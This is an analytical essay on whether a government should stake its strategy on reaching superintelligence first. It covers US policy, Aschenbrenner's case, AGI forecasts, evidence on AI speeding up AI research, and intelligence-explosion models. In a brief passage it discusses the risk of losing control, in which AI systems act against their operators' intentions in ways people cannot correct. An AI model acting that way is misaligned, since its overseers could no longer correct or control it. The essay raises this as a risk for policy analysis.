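# The superintelligence bet in national strategy: what a government would need to believe to put frontier AI above all else

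## The frontier-first strategy and the beliefs it rests on

A frontier-first strategy is a national strategy that puts being first to superintelligence ahead of every competing goal. Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. People who favour the strategy, most of them Americans with China in mind, believe that the first state to build it would gain lasting dominance over all the others. The usual alternative is a balanced strategy, in which a state supports the most advanced AI alongside wide adoption of existing AI, safety work and its other national priorities. Supporters of both strategies want their country to be good at AI, but they would choose differently when goals conflict, for instance when a safety test would delay a new model by three months, or when a region has enough spare electricity for a data centre or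 a steelworks but not both.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it refers to change as AI improves. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work, and it could do any desk job competently. A superintelligence would far outperform every living specialist.

Writers on strategy often blur the distinction between AGI and superintelligence. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* describes AGI as systems that equal or better humans in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is much closer to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also sets the bar high, at the level of the most competent humans in every domain.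 The distinction matters because AGI in the weaker sense could be close while superintelligence is still far off.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that SI covers exactly what US law already defines as AI, and that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a better definition. Under the current definition, a program that sorts an agency's mail can be SI. When an American official talks about winning the race for super intelligence, a listener cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the official means a machine smarter than all humans or the AI industry at large.

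Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, government, armed forces and other countries. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take their definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". That requires far more than the strongest army or the largest economy. The United States has had both for decades, yet other states have kept their independence and their nuclear weapons.

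### What the strategy asks of a government

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a state races to AGI when everything it does about frontier AI is motivated mainly by reaching AGI faster than others. Such a state avoids rules and self-restraint that would slow its own developers, and it tries to slow its rivals'.

In practice, the strategy combines several policies. The state spends public money on long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies so that development moves faster than private investors might fund alone. It gives the project priority access to power and chips. The USCC, for example, wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the Pentagon's highest priority grade for orders, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before any others. The state also restricts exports of advanced chips to rivals and keeps model weights and research methods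 secret from their spies. At home, it loosens regulation that might delay the companies.

Each of these leaves someone or something worse off. Other buyers of turbines and chips wait longer. Compute used to train the next model can't run the current one for hospitals and tax offices. Scientists publish less, allies get less access, and the government comes to see talks with its rival as a trap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think safety suffers too, because a racing state is willing to trade some of it for speed. Advocates of the strategy dispute that last point more than any other.

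### From an essay to the White House

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), from the news site Transformer, dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the idea spread among officials that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got it first.

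Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known public case for these ideas in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He starts from an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems improving AI. It would give a country billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, who could do decades of military research in a few years. To illustrate a gap of that size, he cites the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons he estimates were 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

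Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could give a country a decisive military advantage, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast enough. He thinks the advantage would extend even to nuclear forces: better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. The same factories could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or what obstacles would slow progress, but he holds that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike inventions.

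Aschenbrenner does not take an American win for granted. China could make adequate chips, he wrote, though with perhaps two to three times worse performance for the money. In a decade it had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, and he expected power to be the tightest limit on the largest training clusters. Above all, he judged security at American laboratories so weak that China could easily steal the key algorithms, or the weights of an automated AI researcher, and start an intelligence explosion of its own. Secrecy therefore matters more to his strategy than most summaries of the essay suggest. On his own premises, if America fails to secure its laboratories, it has no lead to exploit and the Gulf War comparison does not apply.

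He argues that a lead gives a country time for safety work. A country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could stop for six months during the intelligence explosion to check that it can trust its systems, or move a large share of its compute to safety research. He considers a treaty with China fanciful because either side could gain too much by breaking out of it, and wants the democracies to win first and then impose safety rules on everyone else, as he says the United States did with nuclear non-proliferation. He is more tentative about China's intentions than his tone suggests. In 2024 he was forecasting a Chinese race for AGI, writing of what will happen once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI" and asking readers to assume a full Chinese effort.

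The idea reached Congress that November. In the first of its 32 recommendations, the USCC asked lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but they were voting on everything in it, from Taiwan to online shopping, so the vote is weak evidence of how closely each of them had examined this one recommendation. A journalist writing the same day in The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for it "threadbare".

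The commissioners' own explanation supports some of that criticism. Michael Kuiken, who had introduced the proposal, told Axios (2025) that the work would run through contracts with AI companies, as the Apollo programme had, and that America should assume China might surprise it at any time instead of waiting for intelligence reports. That assumption is defensible as a planning rule, but it isn't evidence that China was racing. When Axios asked about humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken granted that there were risks to confront along the way, but his main answer, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability", addressed who should hold AGI and not whether the holder could control it.

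Within days of returning to office in January 2025, President Trump issued an order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and commissioned an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). The administration published the AI Action Plan that July. Its official summary, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI and says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits.

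Building an ecosystem is a different goal from building a superintelligence. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", which includes chips, software and models. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Transformer, which collected both remarks, describes a government that kept the Biden-era language of a race but made diffusion the goal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the Action Plan as an example of political support for racing, but it fits their own definition badly. They require a race to have a clear end state, such as a decisive strategic advantage, and market share doesn't provide one.

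The president and his allies used stronger language about the AI race in 2026. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, and Senator Jim Banks spoke of "a moral race" (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America in the lead in a technology "which many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution" (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*). The front page of a government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, now declares a race for super intelligence, but the text just below still describes the prize as the largest AI ecosystem and the power to set standards.

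### How far governments have gone

By December 2026 no government had adopted the whole package. The United States has come nearest, and its record is uneven.

Export controls are the most developed part of the strategy. *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026) reports that the Commission's latest annual report calls China's shortage of compute considerable and attributes it mainly to the American controls. That same week in November, the US government issued a rule against a large loophole, the remote use of Nvidia chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. But Washington had also approved sales of Nvidia's Hopper chips to China, which a government that put the frontier above all else would hardly have done. Nvidia announced only that week that it would stop shipping them.

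Regulation is light as well. Trump threw out his predecessor's AI rules, and in December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws, a step listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). When the administration unveiled an accord with the industry in September 2026, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Yet oversight grew a little that year. The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its first lines but also directs agencies to oversee advanced systems more closely. It requests that companies give the government a month of access to advanced models before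 release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The United States falls furthest short of a Manhattan Project in public mobilisation. Its closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission of November 2025, under which the energy secretary is to combine the national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data into one research system. But the mission's aim, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), is to use AI to speed up science, which is a form of diffusion. The Super Intelligence Force is also smaller than Trump first suggested. Klippenstein's *Trump Announces New “AI Force”* (2026) reported that Trump said on 19 September he was "forming the AI Force, much like I did" the Space Force, a branch of the military. Two weeks later it was a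 four-member team under Jay Clayton, set up to coordinate federal efforts, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026).

Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Private investors are making most of the United States' enormous bet on frontier AI. On priority for inputs, the government has sped up federal permits for data centres. This helps the builders but, unlike a DX rating, does not move other buyers down the queue. The government has made the least progress on secrecy. Private firms hold most of the models and the knowledge of how they work, Segal observes, and even officials who want to know what is coming depend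 on those firms to tell them.

Judging by its published plans, China has not adopted the package either. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main blueprint, and no move to centralise compute. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that Chinese developers compete in areas other than the frontier. Smaller AI powers such as Japan, India and the European Union mostly hope that using AI well will matter as much as inventing it.

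### The chain of beliefs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it gives a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends on who holds that advantage, and someone else is racing or will. In their wording, the advantage comes from "successfully controlling AGI, while competitors do not." This adds two large assumptions: that competitors will continue to lack AGI for long enough to matter, and that the builder can control it at all. A government about to stake its budget on the argument needs to state both explicitly, which brings the total to six.

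1. Superintelligence is near. If it is decades away, the case for urgency falls. A state could still fund research towards it, but it would have no reason to starve its other priorities now.

2. Whoever has it first gains a decisive strategic advantage. If superintelligence proves very useful and no more, the case for ranking it above everything else falls, and AI becomes one important industry among several. The countries that came second could together resist the winner, and might catch up.

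3. It matters who holds that advantage. If a government could live with another holder, its reason to be the winner falls. Washington can hardly be relaxed about Beijing here, since an opponent able to dominate everyone is a threat whatever its present plans. An American ally such as Britain or Japan might reasonably prefer to lean on the American project and spend its own money elsewhere.

4. A rival is racing, or soon will be. If none is, the need for haste falls. The leader can test more, go slower and still arrive first, and by sprinting it may frighten the rival into starting.

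5. The lead outlasts the rivals' catch-up time, meaning the time a follower needs to match what the leader has reached. If they can copy or steal the system within months, the promise of lasting dominance falls, and the leader has paid the full price of something everyone soon shares.

6. The winner keeps control of what it builds. If AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot correct, which is what loss of control means, then the belief that winning is good falls. It no longer matters much whose flag flies over the data centre.

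Being wrong about whether AI can be controlled is worse than being wrong about timing or about how fast rivals copy. With those mistakes, a government wastes money and neglects other work, but if it is wrong about control, it hurries towards a disaster. Its rival would suffer the same disaster, and so has reason to want it to slow down.

Believing that a lead would be large enough to be decisive is different from believing that it would last long enough to use. How long it must last depends on how fast the state can turn a capability into force. Aschenbrenner describes both extremes. If superhuman hacking alone could shut down a rival's military, a lead of a few months might be enough. If dominance takes millions of interceptors and billions of drones, the leader first has to build the factories, and it needs years during which nobody copies its models or attacks the factories.

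The links also affect one another. An intelligence explosion would bring superintelligence closer, make the first holder's advantage larger and leave followers further behind, so a government that expects one should be more confident in those three links. But it should also see more danger in the strategy and be less confident in control, because people would have only months to learn how to manage systems that change every week.

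One answer proponents give on control, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out before criticising the strategy, is that research on alignment (making AI systems act as their users and designers intend) depends on having advanced systems to study and to use as assistants. If that is right, slowing the frontier also slows the safety work, so delay does little for safety. Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead to proceed more cautiously is somewhat at odds with this, since it assumes that extra time is very valuable. The two can be reconciled if extra time matters little now but a great deal near superintelligence. A state that follows this reasoning has to recognise when it has reached that point, and then stop while a rival is closing in.

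Another supporting argument is that well-behaved AGI would cure diseases and raise incomes, so the sooner it arrives, the better. This is no reason to want AGI before China has it, and a balanced strategy could serve the same goal equally well.

A government doesn't need to be certain of all six beliefs, because stakes this large can justify acting on modest odds. The odds it should require depend on how much the country would lose if the strategy turned out to be wrong. Some proponents also treat racing as the dominant move in a prisoner's dilemma, the best choice whatever the rival does, but the payoffs in that argument depend on the same six beliefs.

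### Who gains from the race story

Critics charge that AI companies promoted the idea of a race with China in Washington because they profited from it. Transformer makes this case most fully. The *New Yorker* reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, questioned by senators about a privacy scandal, warned them that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese firms pull ahead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill to require safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests that included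 looser copyright rules. Palantir and Scale AI pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after his essay appeared. It reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

The pattern is hard to dismiss, and the companies' disagreements make it more telling. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter chip controls so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company cites the same race to support the policy that suits its business or outlook.

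None of this shows that the story is false. Whether superintelligence is near depends on what AI systems can do and how fast they improve, not on who profits from the claim. Transformer grants that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and it bases its argument that the race is overstated on Chinese policy documents and spending, which is the right kind of evidence. Transformer also has an interest in the debate. It discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and backed research centres that shaped the Biden-era controls.

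The companies' motives affect how much weight their unsupported claims deserve, and the discount should differ from claim to claim. The companies have a stake in what a government believes about their models, but they also know more than anyone else about what those models can do. A government that threw out their evidence would know very little about the models' abilities, so it is more sensible to check that evidence against outside tests. The companies have the same stake in what a government believes about Beijing's intentions but no comparable knowledge, so their unsupported claims on that subject deserve less weight.

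## Whether superintelligence is near

A government has to judge "near" by how long the effects of its decisions last. Chips bought in 2027 will be out of date in about five years. Laws take years to pass and can stay in force for decades, and a gas plant that supplies data centres may run for forty years. If superintelligence arrives in 2031, all of these choices will affect who builds it. If it arrives in 2055, the chips will be long obsolete and the country will have given up other investments, such as steelworks, for nothing, although the power plant may still be useful. Because a frontier-first strategy takes resources from other goals now, "near" has to mean within about ten years.

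Most forecasters give dates for something like AGI, because they can define it by comparison with human workers. To get a date for superintelligence, a government has to add the time between the two. That could be months or decades, depending on whether an intelligence explosion happens.

### What forecasters expect

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. It was published in a journal in 2025. The median date for an even chance that machines outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for full automation of labour it was 2116. Wording probably accounts for much of the 69-year gap, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks and the two sound like nearly the same achievement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma,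 Bhatt and colleagues for the research institute RAND, attributes the gap to full automation also requiring the economy to deploy the machines, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions.

The dates are also unstable. A survey only one year earlier produced 2060 and 2164. According to Sarma and colleagues, rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

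Forecasting platforms, where volunteers post and update predictions, give earlier dates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the median forecast on one of them, Metaculus, was mid-2030 for the first general AI system. To count, a system has to pass robotics tests and a two-hour typed conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. A system far short of superintelligence could therefore pass, while a brilliant automated scientist would fail if it was clumsy with robots.

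Forecasters who use compute-based models estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that matches a human, then project when money, chips and better algorithms will make that possible. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that the central estimates from both these models and prediction markets fell in the 2030s.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, combines compute trends with assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI systems take over coding in 2027. In December 2025 the group published a new model that put this step several years later, largely because the group expected partial automation to speed up AI research less than it had assumed before.

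Company leaders tend to give the earliest dates. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes that if AI keeps improving with computing power as it has for a decade, "only a year or two longer" will probably be enough to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He has a financial stake in that belief, but he has also seen models that outsiders have not.

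Much, but not all, of the disagreement comes from definitions. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Nobody can say which of them forecasts well, because AGI forecasters, unlike weather forecasters, have no resolved forecasts to calibrate against.

Sarma and colleagues think the general shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because several independent methods show it. The methods aren't fully independent, though. Survey respondents, platform users and modellers all watch the same product launches and the same few benchmarks, so one surprising model can change all their forecasts at once. The shift is still evidence that AI has improved faster than most experts expected, but it doesn't show that the new dates are right.

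### What the models could do in 2026

The most influential of those benchmarks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. It measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, by how long each task takes a person. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) traces the trend through the company's own Claude models. In March 2024 the best of them could complete tasks that take a person four minutes. A year later the figure was an hour and a half, and a year after that it was 12 hours, a rate of doubling every four months. The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, about the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

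Even if that number rose without limit, that wouldn't amount to superintelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that an infinite task length would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the benchmark, which are routine professional computer work. Such a system could still learn slowly, forget what it learned last week, or lack original ideas.

The mathematical results are better evidence on originality, because nobody had these answers before and so no model could have copied them from its training data. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard some logic problems must be, on which computer scientists had built many other results. The refutation, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, came with a machine-checked proof. In November a proof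 made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Mathematics suits current training methods unusually well, since a computer can check a proof and reward the model for a correct one. Ord warns that performance may level off in fields without such a check. Military strategy and diplomacy lack one, and a superintelligence by the usual definition would have to excel at both.

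The most important evidence on timing is how much AI contributes to building AI. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also has a standard test in which a model tries to speed up a small training program. In May 2025 its model averaged a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

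Claude has also done whole research projects, within limits. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open safety problem, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic then measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability the agents closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

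Anthropic says choosing what to work on is the part of research that remains mostly human. To test Claude's judgement, the company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked various models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. The 64% is weak evidence of whether Claude has better judgement than a researcher, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had erred and used another copy of Claude as the judge. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative.

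It is harder to say how much all this speeds up AI progress. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was lower. METR, reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in May 2026, found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

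The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a much smaller speed-up, of 1.6 times in engineering and only 1.15 to 1.2 times in overall AI progress. Overall progress speeds up less because engineers are only some of the researchers, researchers also need compute for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress. A fourfold increase in each employee's output could therefore speed up the arrival of the next breakthrough by much less than a factor of four.

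AI progress has sped up, whatever the cause. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. On Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks, reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

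Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, and some observers took this as a sign that AI was speeding up its own development. nostalgebraist, a blogger on the LessWrong forum, offers the simpler explanation that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's about a year later. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds that Anthropic may have made an unusually large jump in training compute, which it couldn't repeat every year.

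Outsiders can't settle the question, because the best evidence is confidential. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR reported that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to conclude from it. In another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

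### How an intelligence explosion would work

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Modern versions of the argument start with software. An AI company today has a fixed number of researchers looking for better algorithms. Once AI systems can do that work, the size of the company's research workforce depends on how much compute it has and how efficiently its software uses it. If the automated researchers find a way to run the same model with half the compute, the company can run twice as many of them on the same chips, and this larger workforce can look for the next improvement.

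Most inventions help their inventors without setting off an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the first successful plain-paper photocopier, which Xerox released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, so Xerox's own researchers could design the next copier slightly faster, but this feedback loop died out almost at once.

The AI loop would also die out unless each doubling of cumulative research effort produced more than one doubling of software efficiency, and kept doing so over many doublings. Researchers call the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort *r*. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

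Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and *r* is 2. Each further doubling then needs about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many automated researchers are doing it, so it takes about 0.7 times as long. The doublings take 12 months, then about 8, 6 and 4. If *r* is a half, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last, so it takes twice as long even with twice as many researchers. The doublings then take 12 months, 24 and 48.

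Ord gives the standard equation behind these models:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

A is software efficiency, C is compute and δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ, which is at most 1, is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate more of each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With compute held fixed, growth becomes explosive when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when *r* is greater than 1.

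MacAskill and Moorhouse cite studies of past software progress in which *r* was usually above 1. They conclude that once AI can do the research, there is a roughly even chance that progress will accelerate by itself. In Grace and colleagues' survey of researchers, the median respondent thought the argument for an intelligence explosion about as likely to be right as wrong, and the answers had barely changed since 2016. But the median respondent gave only a 20% chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of machines outperforming humans, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years.

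### What could stop it

Compute is the most obvious obstacle. AI researchers learn which ideas work by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If a million automated researchers share the chips that a thousand people used before, each gets a thousandth as much compute for experiments. They could partly make up for this by choosing better experiments and learning more from small ones, which is one reason the tests of Claude's research judgement matter.

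Growing compute may also have made past software progress look better than it was. Many new algorithms help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In recent years, companies used new algorithms in ever larger runs, so the benefit of each one grew. During a software explosion, compute would stay roughly constant, so the benefit would stay small.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the size of the problem with invented numbers. In the example, a company trains one model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and another in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model with the 2025 algorithms, so the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tests them at the 2025 scale, the gain might be only 2.5 times. Davidson concludes that the correction is small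 if companies measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. But he is guessing about how they measure it, and he asks them to publish the data.

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published better evidence on the roles of algorithms and compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan wrote that public estimates had typically been too high and that better algorithms had dominated recent progress. His colleague Sam McCandlish said the same publicly, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Earlier, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as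 efficient each year.

This makes a software explosion more plausible, because software has evidently driven most of the progress already. It also somewhat weakens the compute-based forecasts. Modellers who overestimated training compute attributed too much progress to chips and too little to algorithms, so their models probably overstate how far a shortage of chips or electricity would slow progress. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's researchers found their algorithms while the company's stock of chips was growing quickly, and nobody knows how many they would have found with a fixed stock.

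The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion would start. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count his *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) among what may be the strongest arguments against one. Thorstad argues that a prediction of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence, which its supporters have not provided. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step, such as making chips, can hold up an otherwise fast process, and that machines run into physical limits. In fields such as chess, he notes, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvement in performance.

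The chess argument is the weakest of these. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen in a straight line, but as Ord points out, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. The programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent rose exponentially. The same objection applies to people who cite a rising graph as evidence of an explosion, since they too may have chosen a scale that favors their conclusion.

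Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but the returns condition already includes this through β. Whether the condition holds depends on how quickly they get harder to find, and the estimates are too rough to settle that if *r* is near 1. The bottleneck objection is harder to answer. In the past data, people, chips and money all grew together, so we can't tell from them what would happen if only the research workforce grew.

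Ord adds that the standard equation treats improvement as continuous, but each round of improvement takes time, which he calls the generation time. An automated researcher can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds. Training a better model takes months, and inventing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Ord proves that capability can shoot up towards infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks this is very unlikely.

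He expects an explosion to go through phases instead. Progress speeds up as machines replace people and the loop gets shorter. When the loop can't get any shorter, progress continues at a fast but steady exponential rate. Finally it levels off, possibly well below the limits of intelligence, for instance because AI systems have run out of useful training data or because neural networks can do no better.

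This should give a government little comfort, because even if AI made research only ten times faster, without an explosion, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Officials also cannot wait for proof, because Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. If a model's abilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the growth would look explosive, but that pattern could continue forever without the abilities becoming infinite.

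Superintelligence could also arrive without a feedback loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before hitting limits on power and other inputs, probably within a decade, and that algorithms would become about 1,000 times more efficient over the same period. That route depends much more on new power stations and chip factories, which are slow to build.

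The odds from the returns argument apply only once AI research has been automated. If a government puts the chance of automation by the mid-2030s at 70%, and the chance of acceleration afterwards at 50%, its chance of an intelligence explosion is 35%. A government that starts at 40% gets 20%. To estimate the chance of superintelligence, either government would then subtract something because the explosion might level off early, and add something for the slower route. Both starting points are defensible on the evidence of 2026. A state would find it equally hard to justify treating superintelligence within ten years as certain and ignoring the possibility.

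### The normal-technology view

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against expecting sudden change. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They have since stressed that "normal" doesn't mean trivial or predictable. Their argument covers both what AI systems can do and how quickly people put them to use, and one part has held up better than the other.

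Part of the essay's argument about capability is now out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor expected few real-world intellectual tasks in which AI would far outperform trained people, as it does in chess. Speeding up training code is now such a task, and the mathematical results of autumn 2026 suggest that proving theorems is another. The two authors also warned that models could do well on tests and still be of limited use on the job. That gap has narrowed greatly in software, where Anthropic's engineers now direct and review code that Claude writes.

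The argument about slow social change has held up better. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their factories around them. Amodei expects powerful AI very soon, but even he notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulators, and he fears that a flood of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm the system. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to the Covid vaccines. American regulators met to discuss the first of them almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice of such a meeting, which better AI would not shorten.

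Slow adoption limits how quickly superintelligence would change a country and add to its national power, but it has much less effect on how quickly a company can build superintelligence. An AI company needs no regulator's approval to use its own models for research, and its staff are among the most eager adopters. Even so, Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once Claude writes code faster than engineers can read it. An automated reviewer already checks every proposed code change at the company, which calculates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public chatbot.

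## Whether an AI lead gives military dominance

A state that built the first superintelligence would initially have a set of model weights and the data centres to run them, while its rivals would still have all their submarines, missiles and soldiers. To dominate them, the state would have to turn the system's intelligence into the means to coerce them. That takes several steps, and AI could speed up some of them far more than others.

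### From a better model to power over another state

A state building Aschenbrenner's missile shield, with thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile, would start with a model that is better at engineering than any human team. Automated AI research could greatly speed up the development of such a model. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who has long been optimistic about military AI, doubts in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that AGI will arrive as a single jump. If models get better at engineering gradually, the leader gets a series of small advantages, and its rivals have time to respond to each.

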